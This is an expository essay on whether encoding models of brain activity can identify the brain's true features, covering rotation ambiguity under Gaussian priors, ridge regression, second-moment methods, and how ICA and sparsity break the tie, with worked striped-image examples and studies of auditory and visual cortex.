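Gardner and Liu's simulation had eight features and eight orientations. If the features are independent, both models were saturated, and any other eight independent features would have fitted those orientations just as well. But the two models would still agree with 100 orientations, because each two-peaked feature is the same weighted sum of the single-peaked features at every orientation.

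New conditions can distinguish saturated models that are not related in this way. For example, a model with one feature per photograph and a Gabor model with more independent features than photographs are both saturated, but only the Gabor model predicts responses to new photographs.

New conditions can also reveal that two sets had the same span only by accident. Suppose set A measures the contrast of the stripes, while set C records only whether they are present. A fourth image shows both kinds of stripe at half contrast, so set A has values of 5 and 2.5, while set C still has 1 and 1. For voxel 1, set A predicts a response of 10 and set C predicts 20, so one more measurement can distinguish them. Set B is a fixed mixture of the features in set A, so it will agree with set A on every further image. Here set B has values of 5 and −2.5, and with weights of 2.2 and 0.4 it also predicts 10.

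Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte propose comparing models with many features by placing a prior on the weights. Least squares fits every profile in the span equally well, however large the weights it needs. A prior makes some weights more probable than others, so two models with the same span can assign high probability to different profiles, even if both models are saturated.

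## What a Gaussian prior on the weights settles and what it leaves open

A Gaussian prior on the weights lets researchers distinguish some feature sets that least squares cannot, but many different feature sets still make the same predictions.

### The penalty as a hypothesis

Suppose a researcher assumes that every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², independently of the others, and that each measured response includes Gaussian noise with variance σ². For a channel with measured responses y, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a set of weights w proportional to

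exp(−‖y − Mw‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²),

where ‖ ‖² stands for a sum of squares. The most probable weights are those that minimise

‖y − Mw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖².

This is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². The penalty should be heavy when the data are noisy and light when the researcher expects large weights.

This prior is isotropic, meaning it treats all directions in weight space alike. A more general Gaussian prior has a Q × Q covariance matrix Ω. The diagonal of Ω gives the variance of each feature's weights, and the other entries show whether channels with a large weight on one feature tend to have a large weight on another. The corresponding method, Tikhonov regression, replaces the sum of squared weights in the penalty with wᵀΩ⁻¹w.

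Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte trace what such a prior implies for the responses themselves. They use the second moment of the activity profiles,

G = UUᵀ/P,

which has one row and one column for each condition. To find an entry, one multiplies each channel's responses to two conditions and averages the products across channels. In the striped-image example, the three voxels responded to horizontal stripes with 10, 20 and 6, so the first entry of G is (100 + 400 + 36)/3, or about 179. The matching entry for vertical stripes is 47.

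Since U = MW, the second moment equals M(WWᵀ/P)Mᵀ, and the prior makes the expected value of WWᵀ/P equal to Ω. The model therefore predicts

G = MΩMᵀ.

For a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, G fixes everything else about the distribution. Two models with features M₁ and M₂ and weight covariances Ω₁ and Ω₂ are thus equivalent whenever

M₁Ω₁M₁ᵀ = M₂Ω₂M₂ᵀ.

In practice, researchers let the overall scale of G vary, because some people and some brain regions give stronger signals than others. Only the ratios between the entries of G then matter.

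With an isotropic prior of variance 1, G is simply MMᵀ. The three feature sets of the striped-image example give two different matrices:

A and B: G = [[100, 0, 100], [0, 25, 25], [100, 25, 125]]

C: G = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1], [1, 1, 2]]

Sets A and B predict that the average squared response to horizontal stripes is four times the average for vertical stripes, whereas set C predicts that the two are equal. The ratio in the three voxels is about 3.8, which favours A and B, but three voxels are far too few to be conclusive. Least squares cannot use this evidence, because all three sets fit every voxel perfectly.

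### Why rotated features stay tied

Sets A and B tie because the penalty depends only on the sum of squared weights. For the weights that fit voxel 1 exactly, that sum is 5 for both set A (1² + 2²) and set B (2.2² + 0.4²), but 200 for set C.

Ridge regression does not fit the voxel exactly, since it shrinks the weights. These are its results for voxel 1, whose measured profile is (10, 10, 20):

| | λ | Weights | Predicted profile |
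|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 50 | 1, 1 | (10, 5, 15) |
| Set B | 50 | 1.4, −0.2 | (10, 5, 15) |
| Set C | 1 | 7.5, 7.5 | (7.5, 7.5, 15) |

Sets A and B give the same prediction as each other at every λ, but changing the penalty cannot make set C match them. For this voxel, set C's two weights are equal at every λ, so it always predicts equal responses to horizontal and vertical stripes.

The general proof is short. If R is a rotation, then RRᵀ = I, so (MR)(MR)ᵀ = MRRᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ. The features M and MR have the same G, and it remains to show that ridge predictions depend on nothing else. Start from

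Mᵀ(MMᵀ + λI) = (MᵀM + λI)Mᵀ,

which holds because both sides equal MᵀMMᵀ + λMᵀ. Multiplying by the two inverses gives

(MᵀM + λI)⁻¹Mᵀ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

and multiplying both sides by M on the left gives

M(MᵀM + λI)⁻¹Mᵀ = G(G + λI)⁻¹,

with G = MMᵀ. The left side is the matrix that turns measured responses into ridge predictions. The right side contains G and λ but no features.

Early stopping, which Kay and colleagues used instead of a penalty, does not distinguish the two feature sets if each small step follows the gradient of the squared error. When the weights for both sets start at zero, they remain rotated versions of each other after every such step, so both sets give the same predictions.

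### How much freedom remains

Without a prior, any invertible matrix turns Q independent features into an equivalent set, so Q² numbers are free to vary. With an isotropic Gaussian prior on the weights, the remaining freedom is to rotate the features, which leaves only Q(Q − 1)/2 numbers. For two features, that is one number, the angle of rotation. For 1,000 features, the count falls from 1,000,000 to 499,500. The prior removes the freedom to rescale features separately and half of the freedom to mix them.

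Even this reduction holds only if the researcher keeps the prior fixed. If the prior can change along with the features, all Q² degrees of freedom return. For example, if set C has weight variances of 100 and 25 instead of 1 and 1, MΩMᵀ equals the matrix for sets A and B. A poor ridge fit is therefore evidence only against C with equal variances, and C with different variances may do as well as any model.

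The issue arises in every analysis that standardises its features, because dividing a feature by its length is a choice of prior. Standardising set A gives set C, up to an overall scale. Standardising set B gives two features whose G differs from both A's and C's, so A and B no longer tie once each is standardised. The standardised version of A is still not special, because its rotations predict just as well, provided nobody standardises the features again.

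Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate the remaining freedom in the choice of features by drawing three models, each with two features in the same plane. An isotropic prior on the weights gives each model a Gaussian distribution over activity profiles, which they outline with an ellipse. The ellipse is the same for all three models, although their features differ. The first model has a long feature and a short one at right angles, lying along the axes of the ellipse. The second has two correlated features of similar length. The third falls between them, with some correlation and some difference in length.

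The G shared by sets A and B can likewise come from different pairs of features. One pair is at right angles, with lengths of about 14.7 and 5.9. Another has equal lengths of about 11.2 and an angle of about 44° between them. A researcher who sees that the features in the winning model are correlated, or that one is much longer than the other, has so far learned nothing about the brain from this.

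### Moving structure between the features and the prior

*Using multiple high-dimensional feature spaces to model brain activity* (Nunez-Elizalde, 2018) uses the same freedom to fit a model with any Gaussian prior in ordinary ridge software. The method factorises the prior covariance as Ω = EEᵀ, replaces the features M with ME, and runs ridge regression on the new features. Multiplying the resulting weights by E converts them to weights for the original features. A covariance matrix has many such factors E, but they differ only by a rotation, so they all give the same final weights.

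Conversely, any study that transforms its features linearly and then applies ridge regression has in effect placed a particular prior on the weights of its original features. Nunez-Elizalde's main example is the word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. Researchers have used these numbers as features to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. An equivalent model has one feature per word, equal to the number of times the word occurs in each time slice, and a prior under which words with similar embeddings tend to have similar weights.

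Nunez-Elizalde fitted word features to fMRI responses to about two hours of stories, once with an isotropic prior and once with a prior based on word meaning, measured by how often each word occurs near 985 common English words. On a separate ten-minute story, the model predicted responses significantly in about 300 of roughly 150,000 voxels with the isotropic prior and in about 15,000 with the meaning-based prior. This is good evidence that voxels respond similarly to words with similar meanings, but it does not show whether the brain's components correspond to single words, to the 985 embedding dimensions or to something else. Nunez-Elizalde finds the description in terms of words more natural because the embedding dimensions are hard to interpret. That is a reason to prefer it when explaining the model, but it doesn't show what the brain uses.

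*Improving predictive models using non-spherical Gaussian priors* (Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant) applies the same reasoning to the 341 broader categories, such as "canine", that improved Huth and colleagues' predictions while adding almost nothing to the span. These categories could still help because, under ridge regression, a feature can change G without changing the span. Adding them is equivalent to using a prior on the original categories in which the weights for two categories, such as "dog" and "cat", covary in proportion to the number of broader categories they share. The improvement is therefore evidence that related categories evoke related responses, which a model with no "canine" feature can express equally well.

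They also combined two groups of features, one for motion in the films and one for the categories on screen, and gave each group its own variance. This predicted responses in most of visual cortex better than a single variance for both. If the two variances can differ from voxel to voxel, rotations that mix the groups can change predictions. Rotations within a group still leave every prediction unchanged, as in Jung's study, and with 500 features in each group these rotations have 249,500 free parameters. Priors of this kind remain in use, and the Gallant Lab (2025) includes them in its guide to encoding models.

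### What the second moment says about decoding

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte care more about G than about features because, under certain assumptions, G determines how well a downstream neuron could read any property of the conditions from the area.

Let the column f give the property's value for each condition, and let v hold the weights with which a downstream neuron adds up the channels. The strength of the signal it receives is (fᵀUv)². If the noise is Gaussian, independent across channels and conditions, and equally large everywhere, then the noise in the sum depends only on the length of v. For a fixed length, the signal is strongest when v points in the direction of Uᵀf. With v of length 1, its strength is then

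fᵀUUᵀf = P fᵀGf.

The quality of the best linear readout therefore depends on the area's activity only through G. Sets A and B predict the same readout quality for every property, including the features in A and B themselves. The researcher's choice between the two descriptions makes no difference to any downstream neuron that receives the whole pattern.

Real noise usually violates these assumptions, because neurons that fire more also vary more and neighbouring voxels share much of their noise. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe standard corrections. Taking the square root of firing rates makes the noise variance roughly constant, and linearly transforming the channels using their estimated noise covariance makes the noise roughly independent across channels.

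The assumption that the readout has access to every channel is harder to repair. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen imagine someone secretly replacing recordings from primary visual cortex with a rotated version, in which each new channel is a mixture of all the old ones. The researcher would no longer recognise the data, because every channel would respond a little to stimuli everywhere in the visual field. Yet G and the overall accuracy of a ridge model would be unchanged. This rotation mixes the channels, whereas the feature fallacy concerns rotations that mix the features, but neither kind affects G. A real neuron, however, receives input from only some of the cells in an area, so rotating the channels could change what it can read. G leaves out how information is spread across cells, which may matter a great deal to how the brain works.

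### Methods that never fit features

Two other common methods work with the second moment directly. Representational similarity analysis compares how far apart the activity patterns for different conditions are. The squared distance between the patterns for conditions i and k, divided by the number of channels, is

Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢₖ + Gₖₖ.

For the striped images, the predicted values are:

| Pair of images | Sets A and B | Set C |
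|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical | 125 | 2 |
| Horizontal and both | 25 | 1 |
| Vertical and both | 100 | 1 |

Sets A and B predict that adding vertical stripes to horizontal ones changes the pattern much less than adding horizontal stripes to vertical ones. Set C predicts equal changes. The method can therefore distinguish C from the others, but not A from B.

Pattern component modelling instead calculates how probable the measured responses are if the activity profiles come from a Gaussian distribution with a given G. It averages over all possible weights rather than estimating them. Both methods make it clear that rotated features are equivalent, because each model enters the analysis only as a matrix of distances or as G. Switching from ridge regression to either method removes the temptation to interpret individual weights but adds no information about which features are right.

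The results of these methods also depend on how good the prior is. Nunez-Elizalde argues that similarity analysis can choose the wrong model when some features matter more to a brain area than others, and reports a case in which it failed to choose a Gabor model for primary visual cortex. The striped images show how this could happen, since set C would score lower than set A simply because of the scale of its features. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte allow G to be a weighted sum of several parts, with the weights estimated from the data. This makes the test fairer to each group of features but the prediction less specific.

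### How much the prior helps

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte measured the benefit of a prior in three simulated experiments. One had five conditions, each the movement of a single finger, and another had 31, each a combination of fingers pressed at the same time. Both experiments compared a model based on the muscles each movement requires with one based on how people move their fingers in daily life. The third experiment had 96 images and seven models, one from each layer of an artificial neural network.

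Every simulated data set had eight runs and 160 voxels. The researchers generated the voxels' true activity profiles from one model's G, added noise and checked whether an analysis ranked that model above each rival in turn. Guessing would be right in half of these comparisons. They repeated the procedure 3,000 times for each model and setting.

Without a prior, each model had to be limited to its leading principal components. Selection was most accurate with two components in the five-finger experiment, three in the chord experiment and five in the image experiment. Accuracy fell as more components were added, and reached chance once the models were saturated, at one component fewer than the number of conditions.

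With a prior, accuracy rose with the number of components, so there was no need for a cut-off. When models were scored by correlation, using a prior improved accuracy at every number of components. Pattern component modelling did slightly better still, beating ridge regression by 0.85 to 1.98 percentage points. Theory predicts this lead, since the simulated data met all the method's assumptions exactly. Real data will not, so the accuracies themselves may be optimistic.

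The simulations strongly support using a prior to choose between models, but not to identify features, because the true profiles came from a matrix G and the "correct" model was whichever one had that matrix. For the two finger experiments, the researchers never proposed any features. They calculated the predictions directly from the correlations between finger movements or between muscle activities, then used the principal components of G as features because ridge regression needs some.

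### A finding without features

The finger simulations grew out of a real experiment, which is summarised in *Structure of population activity in primary motor cortex* (Arbuckle, Weiler and colleagues, 2020). Fingers that tend to move together in everyday life evoked more similar patterns in the hand area of motor cortex. Everyday movement accounted for nearly all of the differences in similarity between fingers, and explained them better than muscle activity or an orderly map of the fingers. This suggests that the way people use their hands shapes the organisation of motor cortex. Researchers can draw this conclusion without settling on features, because it is about G and would be equally true if the features were individual fingers, hand synergies or any rotation of them.

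A finding of this kind can still be wrong. Arbuckle and colleagues tested it on nine people who pressed with each finger in two directions, by bending it (flexion) and by straightening it (extension). The predicted distances between patterns correlated with the measured ones at 0.73 within flexion and 0.80 within extension. But a finger cannot bend and straighten at the same time, so the model predicted very different patterns for the two movements of the same finger, whereas the measured patterns were very similar. Across all ten movements the correlation was only 0.09, when the highest possible given the noise was about 0.88. The correlation for the muscle model was only 0.15.

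In monkeys performing the same task, the firing of individual neurons clearly distinguished the two directions. Arbuckle and colleagues suggest that fMRI mainly reflects the inputs to motor cortex and the activity circulating within it. Flexion and extension of a finger may share these inputs and this activity even though the outputs differ. The model's failure led to a new hypothesis about the circuit, again without anyone having to decide which features the cortex uses.

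The same approach can follow changes during a single movement. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, a study of finger movements, compared the measured distances with several models at each moment. The muscle model fitted best early in the movement, and a model based on the order of the fingers on the hand fitted best later.

### Testing with new stimuli

Testing on new images eliminates many candidate feature sets. For example, a set that recorded only whether each kind of stripe was present, with values of 10 and 5, would tie with set A on the three original images, but the earlier image with both kinds of stripe at half contrast would distinguish them. A defender of the original inference might argue that A and B tie because the experiment is small, and that a model that predicts responses to thousands of new images must have the right features.

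New images cannot distinguish set B from set A, even with a Gaussian prior on the weights. For example, with the ridge weights for voxel 1, both sets predict a response of 7.5 to the half-contrast image.

To see why in general, write f(x) for the list of feature values of stimulus x. Under an isotropic prior, the ridge prediction for a new stimulus depends on the features only through the products f(x)ᵀf(x′) for pairs of stimuli. Rotating the features turns f(x) into Rᵀf(x), and

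(Rᵀf(x))ᵀ(Rᵀf(x′)) = f(x)ᵀRRᵀf(x′) = f(x)ᵀf(x′).

Every product stays the same for any stimuli, including kinds that nobody has yet tested. Generalisation to new stimuli is excellent evidence that a model computes the right similarities between them, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

### The Bayesian reply

Another defence is that a successful fit should make it more probable that the brain uses the features in the model. A hypothesis becomes more probable when it predicts something surprising and the prediction comes true.

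This is correct, but the data still cannot distinguish between sets that make the same predictions. Suppose a researcher thinks that exactly one of the sets A, B and C, each with an isotropic prior, describes the components the brain uses. The researcher gives A and B a probability of 0.3 each and C a probability of 0.4. The data then turn out to be 20 times as probable under A as under C, and the same is true of B because A and B make the same predictions. The probabilities become about 0.48 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.03 for C.

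Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that a model's success "does not provide evidence in favor of the particular feature set chosen". Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, since the probability of A has risen from 0.30 to 0.48. But A gained only at C's expense, and B gained just as much. Success is evidence for every feature set in the equivalent family over those outside it, but it cannot change the odds between two members of the family.

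Those odds may have been unequal from the start. If the researcher had begun with 0.45 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.5 for C, the same data would raise A to about 0.86 and B to about 0.10. A is now probably right, but it is nine times as probable as B only because the researcher thought so beforehand. That earlier judgement needs its own support. Recordings of neurons in early visual cortex provide some for Gabor filters. For most semantic categories and hand synergies, the main attraction of the chosen features is that they are easy to name, which is weak evidence about the brain.

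With 1,000 features, the alternatives to any chosen set form a continuous space of 499,500 dimensions, so a researcher who considered them all equally likely would give no single set any appreciable probability. To favour one set, the researcher needs independent evidence or a different assumption about the weights. For voxel 1, the absolute values of the exact-fit weights add up to 3 in set A and 2.6 in set B, so unlike the ridge penalty, a penalty on that sum would differ between the two sets.

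## The case that sparsity or independence picks out one basis

Rotated feature sets score equally well under a Gaussian prior because the Gaussian has a symmetry that other priors lack. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews a long line of statistical work that exploits this difference. If the weights on different features are independent and not Gaussian, the data can determine the features, apart from trivial changes. On this view, the ambiguity in ridge regression comes from a convenient assumption, and researchers can remove the ambiguity by changing that assumption.

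The second moment G leaves out how widely a feature is spread across neurons. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte accept that this omission "may be viewed as an advantage or a disadvantage". Methods meant to identify a unique basis rely on this kind of information.

### Why the Gaussian is the exception

Suppose a channel's weights on two features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. Apart from a constant, the density of the pair is

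exp(−w₁²/2) × exp(−w₂²/2) = exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)/2).

The right-hand side depends only on w₁² + w₂², the squared distance from zero. If we plot each channel as a dot, with its two weights as coordinates, the dots form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so we cannot tell from the cloud which two axes produced it.

The Gaussian is the only distribution with independent weights that is unchanged by rotation, a result that goes back to John Herschel in 1850. Suppose each weight has density f, and f(w₁)f(w₂) depends only on w₁² + w₂². Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a function of w₁² plus the same function of w₂² must equal a function of w₁² + w₂². Among continuous functions, only straight lines satisfy this. The logarithm of f is therefore a constant plus a multiple of w², which makes f a Gaussian with mean zero.

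A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian. For two independent Laplace weights, the density is proportional to exp(−|w₁| − |w₂|), and its contours are diamonds with their corners on the axes. Rotating the features turns the diamonds, so with enough channels a researcher can determine which way the corners point.

Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the problem by counting equations and unknowns. The second-moment matrix of Q features is symmetric, so it has only Q(Q + 1)/2 distinct entries, while a square matrix of features has Q² unknowns. The shortfall is Q(Q − 1)/2, which is the number of free parameters in a rotation. Non-Gaussian distributions contain information beyond the second moment, which can make up the shortfall.

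### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the standard way to use that information. In the textbook example, two loudspeakers play different pieces of music, and two microphones each record a mixture. ICA recovers the two pieces without knowing how strongly each loudspeaker reaches each microphone. In an encoding model, each feature corresponds to a loudspeaker, each condition to a microphone and each channel to a moment in time. A channel's weight on a feature corresponds to the sound one loudspeaker makes at one moment.

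Suppose a region's channels combine the features in set A, the amounts of horizontal and vertical stripe. The channels' weights on the two features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution with variance 1. A researcher wants to find the features but has only the activity profiles, which all lie in a plane.

The researcher first subtracts the average profile and then whitens the data, which means choosing two features in the plane for which the channels' weights are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Set A, set B and every other rotation of A meet this requirement. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows that whitening always leaves only a rotation undetermined, the same freedom that remains under a Gaussian prior with equal variances.

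To choose the rotation, the researcher looks at higher moments of the weights. A common choice is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. If one adds independent weights of variance 1, using coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on whose squares sum to 1, the kurtosis of the total is

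a₁⁴ × kurtosis₁ + a₂⁴ × kurtosis₂ + …

A channel's first weight under set B is 0.6 times its first weight under A plus 0.8 times its second. The kurtosis of the first B weight is therefore (0.6⁴ + 0.8⁴) × 3, or about 1.62.

| | Correlation between the weights | Kurtosis if the weights on A are Laplace | Kurtosis if they are Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Set B | 0 | 1.62 | 0 |
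| Set A rotated by 45° | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Kurtosis is highest for set A because the fourth powers of the coefficients sum to less than 1 unless one coefficient is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. This makes precise the idea behind the central limit theorem that mixtures of independent quantities look more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. ICA searches for the least Gaussian directions to undo the mixing.

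Kurtosis can miss structure that other measures detect. Forré gives the example of a weight that is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise equally likely to be a or −a. Its kurtosis is exactly 0, although it is not Gaussian. Many algorithms therefore use other measures of distance from a Gaussian.

### What the theorem guarantees

Forré states the main result for data without noise, with as many components as dimensions. Suppose the components are independent, none is constant, and at most one is Gaussian. Then any other set of independent, non-constant components that gives the same data through an invertible matrix can differ from the first only in order, sign, scale and a constant shift. The theorem is usually named after Pierre Comon, who published it in 1994, but Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

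Independence still picks out one basis if only one component is Gaussian, because a rotation has to mix at least two axes. If several are Gaussian, independence can't rule out rotations among them, but it still fixes the other components. With 1,000 features, of which 100 have Gaussian weights, the undetermined rotation has 4,950 free parameters, compared with 499,500 if all the weights were Gaussian.

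In the striped-image example, ridge regression can distinguish set A from set C but not from set B, while ICA can distinguish A from B but not from C because it leaves the scale of each component free. A researcher who assumes that the weights are independent, non-Gaussian and equal in variance can in principle distinguish all three.

Brain measurements are noisy, and Forré proves a version of the theorem that allows Gaussian noise only if no component has an independent Gaussian part. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that if the components combine through an arbitrary nonlinear function, independence and non-Gaussianity are no longer enough. The guarantee therefore depends on the encoding model's linear last step being correct. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) mentions two other ways to avoid the Gaussian problem. One uses signals whose statistics change over time, and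 the other uses signals whose successive values are correlated.

### Sparse weights

A sparse prior makes the more specific assumption that most weights are zero or close to it. The usual version is a Laplace prior, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares.

A channel with the profile (10, 0, 10) responds only to horizontal stripes. Its weights are 1 and 0 under set A, and 0.6 and −0.8 under set B. The squares sum to 1 under both sets, so the ridge regression penalty is the same. The absolute values sum to 1 under A and 1.4 under B. With a density proportional to exp(−|w₁| − |w₂|), the weights are about 1.5 times as probable under A. For twenty such channels, they would be about 3,000 times as probable under A.

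For the three voxels introduced earlier, a sparse prior favours set B instead. Their absolute weights add up to 7.4 under A and 6.6 under B, mainly because voxel 3 responds to B1 alone. A sparse prior therefore does not inherently favour features that are easy to name. It favours set A if most channels specialise in one kind of stripe, and set B if they specialise in B's mixtures. This is an advantage over a Gaussian prior because the data can now distinguish the two sets, but the result means little if the channels do not specialise at all.

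### More features than dimensions

The version of the theorem above assumes that there are no more components than dimensions. But a brain area or a network layer may well use more features than it has dimensions, using each one rarely. Such a list of features is called an overcomplete dictionary. Even when the dictionary D is known, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce any given profile exactly.

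Sparsity can single out one of them. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the classical condition in terms of the spark of D, the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent. If

spark(D) > 2m,

then no profile has two different descriptions that each use at most m features. The reason is simple. If two such descriptions y and y′ gave the same profile, D(y − y′) would be zero. But y − y′ has at most 2m non-zero entries, and no 2m features are dependent, so y and y′ must be equal.

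Suppose the dictionary contains A1, A2, B1 and B2. Any three are linearly dependent because all four lie in one plane, but no two are proportional, so the spark is 3. This makes any description that uses a single feature unique. For example, the profile (10, 0, 10) is A1, and no multiple of another feature equals it. Descriptions that use two features are not unique, since voxel 1 is both A1 plus twice A2 and 2.2 times B1 plus 0.4 times B2. In a space of d dimensions, any d + 1 features are dependent, so the condition can hold only if each channel uses at most d/2 features.

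The spark says nothing about noise. After flipping the sign of B2, the cosine of the angle between it and A1 is 0.93, so a little noise could make a voxel that uses one look like a voxel that uses the other. The restricted isometry condition deals with this by requiring that D roughly preserve the length of sparse vectors. To guarantee a unique description with m features, apply it to every y with at most 2m non-zero entries:

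(1 − δ)‖y‖² ≤ ‖Dy‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖y‖².

If δ is less than 1, y = 0 is the only such y that gives a profile of zero, so the earlier argument for uniqueness holds. If δ is small, sparse descriptions that differ substantially give substantially different profiles. A small enough δ also ensures that minimising the sum of absolute weights finds the sparsest description, which would otherwise require an impractical search through combinations of features. For the four striped-image features, scaled to equal length, δ is at least 0.93 even when m is 1.

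Both conditions apply to a dictionary the researcher already knows. Learning the dictionary from data also requires enough variety in how the features combine. If every channel that uses A1 also uses A2 in the same proportion, a single feature that mixes the two fits just as well and is sparser. Even when the true dictionary is unique, an algorithm may fail to find it. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues with five active features per sample, the features recovered by ordinary sparse autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.48 with the true ones.

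### Sparse coding of natural images

The best-known success of sparsity in neuroscience is a model that Olshausen and Field published in 1996. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) describes the model as treating a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis images plus noise. The model learns the basis images by minimising the squared error plus a penalty that keeps most of the weights near zero. Each patch therefore uses only a few basis images, whereas sparsity in the encoding model means that each channel uses only a few features.

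When trained on natural photographs, the model learns basis images that are small, oriented patterns of light and dark. These are much like the receptive fields of simple cells in primary visual cortex, meaning the patterns of light and dark that best drive each cell. With a Gaussian prior, the basis images spread over much more of the image patch.

Olshausen and Field did not fit their model to neural responses, so the recordings from visual cortex independently support the basis that sparsity selected. This is evidence that sparsity can find the axes the brain uses, but it does not show that sparsity will do so in areas where nobody has comparable recordings of single cells.

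### Six components of auditory cortex

Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, applied the idea to fMRI. Ten people listened to 165 two-second everyday sounds, including speech, music, running water and a flushing toilet. The researchers arranged the responses of 11,065 voxels in a matrix and, without choosing any features beforehand, looked for a few profiles whose weighted sums would reproduce it.

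They first used principal component analysis to reduce and whiten the data. They then took the components two at a time, tried every rotation on a fine grid and kept the one that made the weights least Gaussian. They repeated this until no rotation helped. Their measure was negentropy, which is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance as the weights, minus the entropy of the weights. It detects lopsided distributions as well as long tails.

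Six components explained more than 80% of the variance that was not noise, and a model with six components predicted held-out data best. One component responded most to low frequencies, one to high frequencies, one to sounds that change quickly, and one to sounds with pitch. Of the remaining two, one responded selectively to speech and the other to music. Of the 30 sounds that drove the music component most strongly, 28 were music and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

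Any rotation of the six components would explain the same variance and predict just as well, so those two results support only the six-dimensional space the components span. The case for these particular axes depends on the non-Gaussian weights and on how well the components match other evidence. The two frequency components match it well, since their weights were concentrated in the low- and high-frequency fields of primary auditory cortex, which the researchers had mapped separately with pure tones.

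The music component depends much more on the method. Individual voxels showed only weak selectivity for music. In the 10% of voxels with the most significant weight on the music component, that component made up about half of the total absolute weight on average, compared with 70% for the speech component in its own top 10%. Norman-Haignere and colleagues explain this by proposing that neurons that respond to music share voxels with neurons that respond to pitch. This is plausible, but a different rotation would have given a different account of the same voxels.

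In a second experiment, the researchers cut speech and music into 30-millisecond pieces, reordered them, and played the result to eight of the participants. The speech component responded more to intact speech than to scrambled speech, and the music component did the same for music. This shows that the components depend on more than brief snippets of sound. The result does not favour these axes over others, because a mixture of the two components would have shown a mixture of the two effects. *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* later used the six components to summarise responses to new sounds, but any rotation of the components would have worked equally well.

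The number of dimensions the researchers could detect depends on the resolution of fMRI, its noise and the choice of sounds, so they do not claim that auditory cortex has only six. *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues, 2022) later extended the approach to recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain and found a component selective for song, which was not among the original six.

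### Components of the visual pathways

In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) applied a related method to three visual pathways: the ventral stream, which supports object recognition; the dorsal stream, which guides action; and the lateral stream, which processes motion and social information. Their data came from four people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner.

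One approach requires every feature value and weight to be zero or positive, and uses priors that favour small values. This can break the tie between rotated feature sets. In the striped-image example, B2 has negative values, which rules out set B. If some channels respond only to A1 and others only to A2, set A is the only non-negative pair that works, apart from order and scale. As with a sparse prior, this result depends on having such specialised channels.

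The researchers extracted 20 components for each person and stream and kept those most consistent across people. In the ventral stream, these responded to faces, bodies, scenes, food and text. The correlation between a component's responses and people's ratings of the images ranged from 0.80 for faces to 0.44 for text. Components in the lateral stream included ones that responded to implied motion, hand actions and interacting groups.

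They then used simulations to check whether their method, sparse component alignment, depends on a system's own axes. The method compares two systems based on how often the same component responds most strongly to both images in a pair. They rotated simulated data by mixing the channels, at angles between about 2° and 9° and in an increasing number of planes. These rotations leave G unchanged, so representational similarity analysis gave a high similarity score between the rotated data and the original. The sparse component alignment score fell as the rotations grew.

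The simulations show that the method is sensitive to the axes, but not that it finds the right ones. Marvi and colleagues also tested whether the method recovered components they had built into the data, and it did so better than principal component analysis. They call those components sparse, but according to their appendix they drew the values from a uniform distribution, which is not sparse. The test is therefore better evidence about non-negative components than about sparse ones.

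On real data, the choice of method changed the conclusion. These are the scores for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, against each stream:

| | Linear encoding | Similarity analysis | Sparse component alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral | 0.180 | 0.347 | 0.187 |
| Lateral | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.047 |
| Dorsal | 0.232 | 0.199 | 0.058 |

Marvi and colleagues conclude that such networks share axes of tuning with the ventral stream in particular. This is less certain because, when they matched network components to brain components one to one, they found only modest similarity in all three streams. If the two systems shared their axes, the similarity should have been clearest in that comparison.

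### When the assumption is wrong

A method that assumes sparsity will return a basis even when the weights are not sparse. Suppose the weights on two features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. ICA can find the features because the weights are not Gaussian, but a sparse prior picks axes rotated by 45° from the true ones. The absolute weights sum to 1 on average for the true features and about 0.94 for the rotated ones. Because 0.94 is the lowest average of any rotation, more data would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong axes.

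fMRI has a different problem, because each voxel averages the responses of hundreds of thousands of neurons. If the neurons' weights were independent, the kurtosis of the average would be that of a single neuron divided by the number of neurons. With 100,000 neurons and a kurtosis of 3 each, it would be 0.00003, which is far too small to detect. The neurons could then be highly specialised even though the voxels looked Gaussian.

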